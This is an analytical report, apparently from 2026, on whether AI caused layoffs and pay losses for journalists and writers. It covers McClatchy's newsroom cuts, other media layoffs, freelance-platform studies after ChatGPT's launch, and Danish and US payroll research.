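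The union said it lost about 40% of its McClatchy members. An Associated Press story a day later, Noveck's *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (2026), cites the union for the same number of layoffs, 90, but gives the share as about 30%. The union would have had about 225 McClatchy members at 40% and about 300 at 30%, so either one of the percentages is wrong or the two use different definitions of membership.

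Noveck's source counted 28 lost jobs and four frozen posts at the Miami Herald, or 32 positions in all. *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) counts 20 union journalists and five managers, about a quarter of the newsroom. The other three of the 28 were presumably neither union members nor managers. Tofel (2026), in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, puts the loss at a third of the newsroom. Both fractions could describe the same cuts, because in a newsroom of about 100, 25 people would be a quarter and 32 positions would be roughly a third.

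*McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom* (Luchetta and Oppie, 2026) reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 journalists and three editors, more than half its newsroom. Mills Rodrigo counts 18 reporters and four editors before the cuts, which leaves nine people. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that 10 of 22 guild members lost their jobs, but it may have used the size of the whole newsroom, also 22, for the size of the guild. KIVI's *Idaho Statesman hit by McClatchy layoffs* reports that seven journalists in Washington State lost their jobs too, in addition to the 10 in Idaho. WKYU (2026), a Kentucky public radio station, reported that those 17 were a third of the union's members in the two states.

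### Did the software take over their work?

Most of the jobs known to have been cut were ones that the content scaling agent cannot do. McClatchy laid off the reporters who covered city hall in Miami and Tacoma, the Charlotte Observer's only two investigative reporters, and a photographer who had worked in Bradenton, Florida, for 27 years. The software needs a finished article to rewrite, so it cannot cover a council meeting that no reporter attends. In Tacoma, the union said, nobody at the paper would now be dedicated to covering city hall, the county government or local schools. That work has largely stopped rather than been automated.

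El Nuevo Herald, the Miami Herald's Spanish-language sister paper, may be an exception. It lost its entire writing staff, and McClatchy could fill the paper by using a language model to translate English stories, much as G/O Media did at Gizmodo. If it does, those writers were displaced in the same sense as the four at Gizmodo, although their original reporting would still disappear.

The software may also have reduced the number of reporters McClatchy wanted, since one reporter's article can now become five pages. If some of the rewritten versions attract more readers than the originals, a manager who judges stories by their audience may conclude that additional original reporting isn't worth its cost. This argument fits Nelson's request for more inventory, but nobody outside the company knows whether executives reasoned this way when they drew up the list of layoffs. The extra checking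 would also have used up part of the time saved.

### The reasons McClatchy gave

Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, told staff in a memo that the company had deliberately maintained its spending on local reporters for five years. "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he wrote. The analysis behind the memo found that consumer revenue had fallen by 41% while spending on local news stayed flat (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). Someone close to the decision told the New York Times anonymously that the layoffs were not about AI and reflected "business performance in some areas".

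McClatchy had a reason to play down AI. A contract ratified in July at its Idaho and Washington papers bars it from using AI to replace staff, and the Sacramento Bee's contract prevents the introduction of AI from directly causing layoffs. An executive who named AI as the cause would have given the unions their case. At a meeting earlier in the year, company leaders had been less guarded, warning journalists to embrace AI-written articles or watch their jobs disappear, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*

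Executives presented a plan called Project Catalyst at another staff meeting on 6 November, two months after the layoffs. Keierleber (2026) obtained a recording for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said the company would take "repeated tasks off of humans" and automate "non-core as well as core functions". The plan also includes four new websites, on crime, coastal life in the South, the outdoors and college sports, in a group that features AI-generated articles and sponsored content. The plan shows what McClatchy wanted to do next and makes rehiring the laid-off reporters less likely, but it is weaker evidence about the September decision. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, said the existing business had to stabilise before the new AI projects could succeed, which suggests that AI had not yet produced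 large savings.

### Could McClatchy afford its reporters?

Mills Rodrigo reports that McClatchy, replying to a formal information request from the Idaho guild, said it did not lay people off because it was unable to pay wages. This seems to remove the most obvious rival explanation. If the company could pay its reporters and chose to spend the money on AI, the case that AI caused the layoffs looks much stronger.

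US labour law gives another reason for that answer. Under the Supreme Court's 1956 decision in *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing*, an employer that tells a union in bargaining that it can't afford to pay may have to open its accounts to prove it, but one that says it is only unwilling to pay usually doesn't. McClatchy's lawyers would probably have advised it not to say it couldn't afford to pay, whatever the state of its finances.

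Other evidence about McClatchy's finances is gloomier. What's New in Publishing, drawing on Keierleber's Straight Arrow report on the earlier staff meeting, gives a $34 million drop in revenue. At the November meeting, Settineri said that debt payments already took up much of McClatchy's profit, and Dorsey said that Project Catalyst could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". This is consistent with the reply to the guild, because a company can lose $34 million in revenue and still meet its payroll, while its owner decides that reporters bring in too little money to justify their pay. So the cuts look like a choice made under financial pressure, though McClatchy had more freedom to choose than a bankrupt company would have had.

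McClatchy had long been under pressure, and two possible explanations for its cuts don't require AI. The hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it out of bankruptcy in 2020 for $312 million. Since then, Tofel writes, the company has closed its Washington bureau and its breaking-news desk, and has held local spending flat through years of high inflation, a cut of about a fifth in real terms. He describes a spiral in which thinner papers lose readers and that loss justifies the next cut. Dudley (2026), in *Whither McClatchy, a once great newspaper company*, suggests that the owner may be preparing to sell the company or break it up.

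### Lost search traffic

AI may have hurt McClatchy more by reducing its traffic from Google than through its use in the company's newsrooms. At the November meeting, executives said paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors by 39%. At the earlier meeting, Tony Hunter, the chief executive, had blamed AI for a similar fall. He attributed 20 percentage points to people using chatbots and other "answer engines" instead of Google, and another 20 to the AI summaries Google places above its search results.

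The split is Hunter's estimate, and McClatchy is suing Google's parent company over the online advertising market, so he has an interest in blaming Google. Even if half the fall would have happened anyway, the company would still have lost about a fifth of its visitors to AI products in one year. That would be displacement by the third route, with the loss caused by another company's software.

AI search can't account for the whole 41% fall in consumer revenue, though. Farmer's five-year period began before ChatGPT launched, and Google did not introduce its AI summaries widely in the US until May 2024, so some of the fall must have come earlier.

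### Would a chain without AI have cut as much?

The nearest comparison is USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, the largest US newspaper chain. In July 2025 it was already making $100 million in cuts while quarterly revenue was down 8.6% (Poynter, 2025). A year later its profit had risen sharply, but revenue was still falling and more cuts were coming (Wildstein, 2026, *Gannett revenue falls as publisher turns to $100 million cost-cutting plan*). It also laid people off in September 2026, a few days before McClatchy did.

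Gannett, McClatchy's biggest rival, was making cuts at the same time, which suggests a problem across the industry. The comparison does not separate AI's effect from other causes, because Gannett's executives were also promoting AI-driven automation and Gannett lost readers to the same search engines. The Associated Press moved 19 US video production jobs to India in the summer of 2026, according to the employees' union, so some of that summer's losses came from cheaper labour abroad.

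Comparing McClatchy's own papers would be more useful. They have the same owner, debt and software, but by Tofel's account the cuts ranged from almost a quarter of the news staff in Charlotte to more than half in Lexington, Kentucky. If the papers that published the most generated articles had also lost the most reporters, the case that the software caused the cuts would be stronger. Even then, the software might not be the cause, since a struggling paper might both use it more and lose more staff.

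On present evidence, the content scaling agent probably played a minor part in the September layoffs. Most of the work it could do was not work the reporters had been doing, and the subscription losses and debt would probably have led to large cuts without it. Lost search traffic is a more likely cause and may have contributed substantially.

### CNET and Sports Illustrated

The technology site CNET began publishing financial explainers generated by its own software in November 2022. It paused the project in January 2023 after Futurism drew attention to it, and corrected 41 of the 77 stories after an internal review. In March, CNET's owner, Red Ventures, laid off about a dozen people. The software was still on hold, so it could hardly have been doing their jobs. The editor-in-chief moved to a new post in charge of AI content strategy at the same time, so the company clearly hoped to use the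 software again. Red Ventures may have made the layoffs in anticipation of later savings, but nothing CNET published then shows that the software took over the work.

In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews by fake authors, with portraits bought from a site selling AI-generated faces. The Arena Group, which published the magazine under licence, said that an outside company had supplied the reviews and assured it that people wrote them. Two months later, many of the magazine's staff learned that they would lose their jobs. The immediate cause was that Arena had missed a $3.75 million licence payment and the brand's owner had withdrawn the licence. Minute Media took over the licence in March 2024 and brought back some of the staff, which it would have had little reason to do if software could produce the magazine. The reviews did not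 cause the layoffs, though both came from a publisher looking for cheap ways to earn money from a famous name.

### Business Insider, BuzzFeed and the Washington Post

Business Insider linked AI and layoffs more openly. In May 2025 its chief executive, Barbara Peng, announced in a memo that it would cut about 21% of its staff and was going "all-in on AI". She attributed the cuts to traffic, saying the company had to be small enough to survive extreme drops that it could not control. It was also leaving most of its commerce business, which earns commission when readers buy the products it recommends. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits to the site from search engines fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Business Insider has since experimented with publishing AI-generated stories under a human editor, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*,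 but that later experiment isn't enough to show that AI replaced the staff who were cut. The traffic losses are a better explanation. AI search may have caused some of them, although Google began testing AI answers more than a year into that three-year period.

The order of events at BuzzFeed gives even less support to the idea that AI caused the cuts. BuzzFeed laid off 12% of its workforce in December 2022, a month before announcing that it would use OpenAI's technology for quizzes and other content. In April 2023 it cut another 15% and closed BuzzFeed News, whose investigative reporting could not be replaced by quizzes. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive, said he had been slow to accept that social networks would not provide the audience or money needed to support free journalism. The AI projects did not rescue the company. In March 2026 it reported a loss of about $57 million for 2025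 and substantial doubt that it could stay in business.

The Washington Post laid off about a third of its staff in February 2026 and closed its sports section. Matt Murray, the executive editor, told employees that the paper would "concentrate on areas that demonstrate authority, distinctiveness, and impact", as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. The Post uses AI to write summaries of its stories, according to Straight Arrow, but those summaries cannot replace the sports reporters who wrote the stories. The paper had reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate that October. Murray also said that traffic from search had fallen by nearly half in three years. AI may well have contributed to that fall, but the Post had enough other problems to explain very large cuts.

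### Employers who say AI did it

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of layoffs announced by US employers, sorted by the reason each employer gives. For 2025 it counted 1,206,374 announced job cuts across all industries. Employers cited AI for 54,836 of them, or 4.5%. More than half of those AI-attributed cuts, 31,039, were announced in October, so a few large announcements can change the annual total considerably. In January 2026, employers cited AI for 7% of announced cuts.

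These figures are based on the reasons employers give. A company that expects AI to save labour next year can cite it today, before any software has taken over a task. The AI count may also miss some cuts. By September 2025, employers had attributed 17,375 job cuts that year to AI and another 20,219 to "technological update", which may include AI. The figures exclude freelancers' lost commissions. McClatchy's September layoffs would not count as AI cuts either, given the reasons in Farmer's memo.

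Critics suspect many employers of citing AI to make ordinary cuts look strategic, a practice they call "AI washing". A chief executive who attributes layoffs to AI can present them to investors as progress, rather than admit that the company failed to keep its customers. The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some companies were doing this. It reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster.

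Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. No employer ticked it in the first months. Employers who overstate the role of AI to investors have no reason to do so to a state labour department, but a company that had replaced people with software might also prefer to leave the box empty.

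## What happened to freelance writers' work and pay after ChatGPT?

Layoff counts don't include freelancers whose clients stop sending work. Platforms such as Upwork record part of this loss, because they keep data on job posts, bids and fees, and show each freelancer's past jobs. Several research groups have used these records to compare writers with other freelancers before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. They agree that writing work fell, but their estimates range from 2% to 50%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they measured.

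### Jobs and earnings per writer

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the Upwork histories of 79,322 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who sold writing, editing and proofreading with those in less exposed occupations. They left out designers and artists, whom image generators might have affected. After ChatGPT's launch, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 2.8%) relative to the comparison group, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2% (2.1% to 8.3%).

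The earnings result is the less certain of the two. The estimate shrank to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped controls such as client ratings and past income, but it grew to 7.4% when they compared only freelancers with similar records.

Both headline percentages are also easy to misread. In an average month only 18% of the freelancers worked, so most of the entries in the data are zeros. A logarithm can't handle zeros, so the researchers used a substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

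asinh(*y*) = ln(*y* + √(*y*² + 1))

For large numbers this scale behaves like a logarithm, so a change of 0.05 means roughly 5%, but that approximation fails near zero. Going from no job to one job is a step of only 0.88, and the average freelancer won about one job every three months. A fall of 0.02 is therefore a much larger share of a writer's work than 2%.

Other results in the same paper suggest how much larger. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about 10% of its earlier level. Writers who did find work took on 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines amount to about 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). Their Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that include many zeros, also implies a fall of about 14%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 24%.

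The earnings figure has the same weakness. With pay measured in cents instead of dollars, the same data would have shown a fall of about 11%, because earnings are multiplied by 100 in months with pay but stay at zero in months without it.

Work fell more for writers with strong reputations. On the paper's scale, jobs fell by 0.041 for writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge and by 0.017 for those without it. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, announced in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) that top performers had suffered most. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers suggest this is because clients see less point in paying extra for a reputation if a cheaper freelancer with ChatGPT can produce similar text.

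But the scale alone could produce this pattern. If one writer usually finds a job in 10% of months and another in 40%, and both lose 14% of their jobs, the second writer's loss looks four times as large on the scale. Badge holders probably had more work to lose, so they may have lost about the same percentage as everyone else. There is much better evidence that a reputation gave no protection than that the best writers were hit hardest.

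In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) also used work histories, from a large unnamed platform. They followed freelancers from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023, and matched those in each occupation with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings. Business writers' jobs fell by about 8% and their earnings by about 32%. Jobs fell in two similar steps, after ChatGPT's launch and after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

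The 32% estimate is doubtful because the same method shows marketing strategists' earnings more than tripling and photographers' almost tripling, which ChatGPT can't plausibly have caused. Many months without work may have distorted these estimates as well. Or construction designers, the comparison group, may have been losing work, perhaps because higher interest rates had slowed building, and that would make almost any other occupation seem to prosper. Ten of the 13 occupations gained relative to construction designers, while business writing, translation and language tutoring lost. That ranking is more believable than the sizes of the effects.

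### Jobs advertised

Job posts show what clients want before anyone is hired. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared posts for work that a language model could automate with posts for work needing more manual skill. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the manual group. According to The Decoder, the data cover 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and posts for writing fell most, by 30.4%. Posts for software and web development fell by about 21%.

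Using Google search data, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that posts fell more in the kinds of work for which more people were searching for ways to use ChatGPT. That makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason it would hit those kinds of work harder.

A separate study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025) grouped about 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 by skill. It classified each skill as replaceable by a language model, potentially complemented by one, or unaffected. The researchers estimated how demand for each kind of skill would have developed without ChatGPT, rather than relying on one comparison occupation. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation ended up 20 to 50% below that estimate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose review Teutloff co-wrote, report that the losses were especially large for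 short jobs.

Short jobs probably fell most because a client who wants one product description can paste the request into a chatbot and judge the result in a minute. A three-month job usually involves knowing the client's products, joining calls and remembering what the client disliked last time, and a chatbot in 2023 was a poor substitute for that. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, similarly distinguishes standardised skills, which are at risk, from complex expertise, which freelancers can combine with AI.

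Freelance work overall kept growing in Teutloff's data. Demand for machine-learning skills rose by 24%, and demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but few content writers could have moved straight into those jobs. Demand for beginners fell even in the skills that AI complements, so writers who retrained in them would have found it harder to find work.

### Competition for the jobs that remained

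The effect of a shrinking market on the freelancers in it depends on how many of them leave. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) could measure both demand for work and the supply of freelancers, using job posts and bids from a large platform between September 2021 and August 2023. The latest revision covers 1.6 million jobs. The researchers sorted most of these into 1,082 small markets by the skills clients asked for. They classed 917 of the markets as closely related to what language models do and used the other 165 as the comparison group. The 917 markets include programming as well as writing and translation, so the averages do not describe writers alone.

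Liu and colleagues found that job posts in the exposed markets fell by 22.1% and bids by 16.8%. Because bids fell less than posts, each remaining job attracted about 14% more bids. They also reported a 31.5% fall in the total value of completed contracts, but they read logarithmic changes directly as percentages, which overstates large falls a little. The exact conversion gives a 27% fall in value, with a confidence interval from 13% to 39%.

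Most of the increase in competition for each job was in programming. In the other exposed markets, which include writing, posts and bids both fell by about 24%, and bids per job rose by only 8.5%. In programming, posts fell almost as much, but many more people kept bidding. The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT helping freelancers write code they could not have written before, and to programming's higher pay, which averaged $345 a job compared with $239 for other work.

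Freelancers with top ratings shifted furthest towards programming. The programming content of the jobs they bid for rose by 7 percentage points, from 36%, compared with 1.4 points, from 28%, for everyone else. The shift seems to have protected freelancers' income. Among those who had earned money before ChatGPT and worked in exposed markets, freelancers who shifted towards programming had no significant loss of income, while those who did not lost 20.8% (confidence interval roughly 10% to 31%).

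These figures do not show that a displaced writer can recover by learning to code. Programming already made up a large part of what both groups bid for, and the researchers counted anyone whose programming share rose at all as having moved, so many of these people were probably programmers who did more programming. Those who did switch may also have been more capable or had more savings to live on while they learned, and might have kept their income anyway.

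### Why 2%, 5% and 30% can all be right

Hui and colleagues counted jobs and earnings per freelancer, while Demirci and colleagues counted posts in a whole category of work. These measures can fall by very different amounts, as an invented example shows. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month and hire for 500 of them, and 250 writers get two jobs each on average. Posts then fall by 30%, to 700, but many of the lost posts came from clients who would not have hired anyone, so hires fall by only 16%, to 420. If 30 writers also quit and delete their profiles, the remaining 220 get an average of 1.91 jobs each, 4.5% fewer than before.

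All three percentages describe the same market, but the smallest leaves out the 30 writers who lost all their work, and the largest includes jobs that nobody would have been hired for.

Liu and colleagues found evidence for part of this. On their platform, posts in exposed markets fell by 22.1%, but completed jobs fell by only about 10%. The average change in income also depends heavily on who is included. Among exposed freelancers who had earned something before ChatGPT, income fell by 11.6%. The estimate drops to 2.3% when those who had earned nothing are included, because their income could not fall. The Upwork sample also includes many people who rarely work, which helps explain why its headline numbers are so low.

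The table applies each estimate to a writer who would have earned $1,000 a month without ChatGPT.

| What fell | Estimate | Monthly income after | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per writer, headline (Hui and colleagues) | 2% | $980 | Same pay per job |
| Earnings per writer, headline (Hui and colleagues) | 5.2% | $948 | The percentage is literal |
| Earnings of exposed freelancers with earlier income (Liu and colleagues) | 11.6% | $884 | Writers resemble other exposed freelancers |
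| Jobs per writer, Poisson method (Hui and colleagues) | 14% | $860 | Same pay per job |
| Earnings of those who did not move towards programming (Liu and colleagues) | 20.8% | $792 | Writers resemble other exposed freelancers |
| Writing posts (Demirci and colleagues) | 30% | $700 | Same share of posts, same pay |
| Posts for replaceable skills (Teutloff and colleagues) | 20–50% | $500–$800 | Same share of posts, same pay |

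A writer who stayed on a platform through the first half of 2023 most plausibly lost roughly $100 to $200. The bottom two rows probably overstate that loss, because some competitors left and some of the lost job posts would never have led to a job. Those rows are a better measure of how far clients' demand for writing fell.

A steady $1,000 a month is also unusual on Upwork. Freelancers in the sample earned an average of $181 a month, and $570 or less in 95% of the months. For the average freelancer, a 5.2% fall is about $9 a month. A writer with four regular clients is more likely to keep all four for a while and then lose one, along with a quarter of their income, than to be paid slightly less by each.

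Even small losses can matter a great deal to freelancers in developing economies, who made up 92% of those on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied. Freelancers with earnings on the platform made about $493 a month. Liu and colleagues estimate that exposed freelancers who did not move towards programming lost around $1,230 a year, or 18% of average output per person in those developing economies.

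### Could something else explain the fall?

The end of a pandemic boom in web content could explain the fall without ChatGPT, if it hit writers harder than the comparison groups. In the Upwork data, writers and other freelancers followed parallel trends before the launch, but those data begin in January 2022, too late to show whether writing had boomed more than other work in 2021. The job-post data begin in January or July 2021 and cover more of the boom. Liu and colleagues also repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had launched in November 2021 and found no significant effect. The end of the pandemic would also not easily explain a second drop in business writing after GPT-4.

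Evidence from image generators offers a less convincing check on the writing result. Hui and colleagues found that designers' and artists' jobs fell by 2.1% and their earnings by 5.2% after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022. They took this as support for the writing result because it involved different workers and a different date. Demirci and colleagues also found that design posts fell, but Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the platform they studied. Either the platforms differ or the result depends on how researchers define the affected jobs, and either could also be true of the writing studies.

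Writers who left the platforms are a bigger gap in the data. Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing. If the writers who did worst were the most likely to leave, the estimated loss is too small. Liu and colleagues' freelancer-level results cover only people who bid both before and after ChatGPT's launch. These people were about 7% of all bidders but made 60% of the bids. The number of new freelancers entering the exposed markets also fell by around 14%. Some of the missing newcomers would have been trying to start a writing career, and no estimate of lost earnings includes them.

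Platform data also cannot show where the clients went. The number of clients posting in exposed markets fell by about 20%. Some presumably began to use ChatGPT instead of hiring a writer, which is displacement. Others may have hired an employee, gone to an agency or paid a trusted freelancer directly, in which case a writer still got the work. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that freelancers seldom work on several platforms at once and that clients do not readily swap online hiring for offline hiring. For something other than AI to explain the results, writing clients would have had to leave in unusual numbers just as ChatGPT arrived, and nobody has proposed a good reason for that.

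Flaws in the comparison groups mostly make the losses look too small. ChatGPT could do some of the work of the less exposed freelancers on Upwork, which is why Hui and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound. Demand for the manual jobs in the study by Demirci and colleagues may also have fallen a little. The losses could look too large if businesses used the money they saved on text to buy work in the comparison group. But in Teutloff's data, demand for replaceable skills ended up far below its own projected path, so growth in the comparison group is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

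The combined evidence that ChatGPT reduced paid writing on these platforms in 2023 is strong, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. The estimates also cover only the platforms, which handle a small part of all freelance writing, mostly short contracts between strangers. Such contracts are the easiest to cancel. Work and pay may have changed very differently that year for magazine freelancers with an established relationship with an editor, or for copywriters on monthly retainers.

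### After 2023

All of these estimates end between April and October 2023, five to eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. In a statement published by Brookings, the Upwork researchers said the declines in work and pay were still widening when their data ended. Liu and colleagues found that posts dropped at once and then kept falling. They suggest that posts could recover later, as freelancers finish changing skills and clients learn which jobs still need a person, but their data cover only the nine months after the launch, which is too short a period to show a recovery.

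There appears to be no comparable estimate of the amount of writing work on a platform in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), who studied what clients respond to when choosing a freelancer on Upwork in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They converted the skills and experience described in each worker's profile into numbers, then measured how well these predicted demand for the worker, compared with the worker's asking hourly rate. After ChatGPT's release, price became more important relative to skills and experience in the more exposed kinds of work.

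That fits the finding that reputation did not protect writers, and it would be bad news for anyone who charges more because they write well. It does not show whether clients are buying more or less writing than in 2023, and nobody has published figures that do. The models of late 2026 are far better than the one whose effects these estimates measure and can handle longer jobs, so a recovery in demand for short, routine writing would be surprising. But the remaining clients may be those who tried a chatbot and decided they wanted a person, in which case the fall in demand could have levelled off.

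### Pay per word and per hour

There is even less evidence on rates, and it does not show a collapse. Among Upwork writers who found work in a given month, jobs fell by 4.7% and earnings by 5.1%, so pay per job barely changed, though the earnings estimate is imprecise. Hui and colleagues also found that the better freelancers did not cut their prices significantly. On the platform Liu and colleagues studied, clients' advertised budgets rose by about 7% in exposed markets outside programming. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs were more complex and paid more.

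Something similar seems to have happened to translators earlier, when Google Translate improved for some languages before others. Translators in the affected languages completed 13 to 20% fewer routine jobs and earned less, but their prices hardly changed, according to a study by Yilmaz and colleagues that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe. Clients seem to have hired translators less often instead of negotiating lower prices.

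Average pay can also rise while every writer is worse off. Suppose a platform has six short jobs at $50 and four long ones at $150, an average of $90. Clients then use a chatbot for four of the short jobs, and competition pushes the price of the long ones down to $140. The average rises 22% to $110, although no job pays more than before and total spending has fallen from $900 to $660. This effect could explain part of the rise in budgets, since cheap, simple jobs were the most likely to disappear.

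None of these studies measures pay per word. Platforms record the fee for a fixed-price job but usually not the word count, and they record hours only when the client pays by the hour. In the British survey, half the freelance journalists had received an offer below 10p a word, but the survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether such offers had become more common.

The missing data on hours matter because writers use language models too. A writer who spent four hours on a $100 article earned $25 an hour. If the fee falls to $70 but a model cuts the work to two hours, the writer earns $35 an hour, 40% more. But to make $1,000 a month, the writer now has to sell 15 articles instead of 10, while clients are advertising fewer.

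## Have employed writers and journalists lost jobs or pay?

Employees are better documented than freelancers because employers report their pay to tax authorities and payroll companies every month. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have searched these records for losses in the occupations most exposed to AI, and so far have found no general fall in pay or employment. In the US, however, young people hold far fewer jobs in those occupations than they would if hiring had kept pace with other work. Writers are such a small part of either country's workforce that they could have done much worse than these results suggest.

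### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) comes closest to answering the question, because journalists are one of the 11 occupations it covers. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, asking whether they had used AI chatbots at work and whether their employers encouraged it. They then linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

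They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with people of the same occupation and sex, and similar age and experience, who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage their use. The users earned more, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it did not. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT, and the gap did not change afterwards. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2% in either direction. Hours didn't change either, and earnings were flat even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

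A second comparison, between workplaces, had the same result. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots stayed within 2% of the level predicted from the other workplaces. The researchers also followed people who had worked at these places before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and found no fall in their hours.

The 2% limit applies to the average of all 11 occupations, which include accountants, teachers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard write that they found no significant effect in any occupation, but their charts by occupation leave out journalists, so the paper gives no estimate or confidence interval for them.

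The size of the sample gives a rough idea of how wide that interval would be. Only 325 journalists completed the 2024 survey. Among otherwise similar workers, changes in earnings varied with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If half the journalists used chatbots and half did not, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them in a single month would be about

1.96 × 0.285 × √(1/163 + 1/162) ≈ 0.062

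or 6 percentage points in each direction. Averaging over a year would narrow the margin, while similar pay changes among colleagues would widen it. Danish journalists who used chatbots could plausibly have lost 5% of their pay without this survey detecting it.

Between 98% and 99% of the journalists who used chatbots said the tools had not affected their earnings, as did every journalist who did not use them. On average, users reported losing about 0.2% of their earnings. Journalism was the only occupation in which users reported an average loss both with and without their employer's encouragement, but the sample is so small that the figure depends on a handful of people. Journalists who used chatbots saved an estimated 2.5% of their working hours, compared with 6.1% for marketing professionals, so in 2024 the time saved would have given editors little scope to cut jobs.

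The charts include marketing professionals, the occupation most likely to contain copywriters, and 1,781 of them answered the survey. The researchers found no significant effect on their earnings or on employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. That is mildly reassuring for copywriters, although the category also includes people who plan campaigns and analyse customer data.

Danish journalism also depends less on the market than US journalism does. About 42% of the journalists in the sample worked in the public sector, where budgets are less sensitive to advertising and search traffic than McClatchy's.

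### How large a loss could the Danish study miss?

A null result for average pay does not rule out large pay cuts in a small occupation. Journalists were about 1.3% of the people surveyed. If chatbots had cut the pay of every journalist who used them by 20% and affected nobody else, average pay across all 11 occupations would have fallen by roughly 0.3%, far inside the 2% limit.

The comparison would also not detect a loss that was equal for users and non-users. In the invented example below, pay before ChatGPT is set at 100.

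| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists who use chatbots | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Journalists who do not | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Difference | | | **0** |

If AI cut everyone's pay by a tenth, a study comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't would estimate an effect of zero. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. It is a realistic worry for newspapers, because a search engine that answers readers' questions takes visitors from a newspaper's site whether or not its journalists use chatbots. The problem is similar for copywriters, since an advertising agency that bans AI can still lose a client who has started to write copy with it.

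Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think the missing effect is small. The 11 occupations together accounted for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT's release. Almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay. In the researchers' model of the labour market, non-users lose out only if the pay or employment of users changes first, and they had found no such change.

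These arguments are more convincing for the 11 occupations combined than for journalists. Denmark had about 9,600 journalists in October 2022, about 2% of the people in the 11 occupations. If a fifth of them had lost their jobs, the stable 20% share would have fallen to about 19.9%, a change too small to notice on a chart. The model also assumes that chatbots affect a firm's output only when its own staff use them, which excludes their use by search engines and by clients who write their own copy. And it assumes that workers who leave one group of employers find jobs with the other, so it cannot represent journalists who leave the occupation.

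The survey also sampled only people who still worked in the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so a journalist who lost a job in 2023 and went into teaching would not have been asked about journalism. Tracking earlier employees of the sampled workplaces partly corrects this, but only for workplaces that still had at least one person in the occupation. If a newspaper had closed or dismissed all its journalists by then, its former staff would be missing.

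The researchers did find one kind of decline. Jobs for people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the exposed occupations, including journalism, which had only 532 Danish workers of that age in October 2022. To see whether AI was responsible, they checked whether young workers' share of jobs had fallen faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. It had not. The confidence interval allowed a fall of at most about a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which employed 43% of the workers surveyed. The largest contribution that chatbot adoption could have made to the overall decline is then:

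0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

Young workers' share of jobs in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. AI adoption could explain at most 23% of that fall, and the best estimate is that it explains almost none. The calculation leaves out employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later but had not yet encouraged anyone to use it.

### Young workers in the United States

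The American evidence on young workers is more recent and more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment growth in each group for people of different ages.

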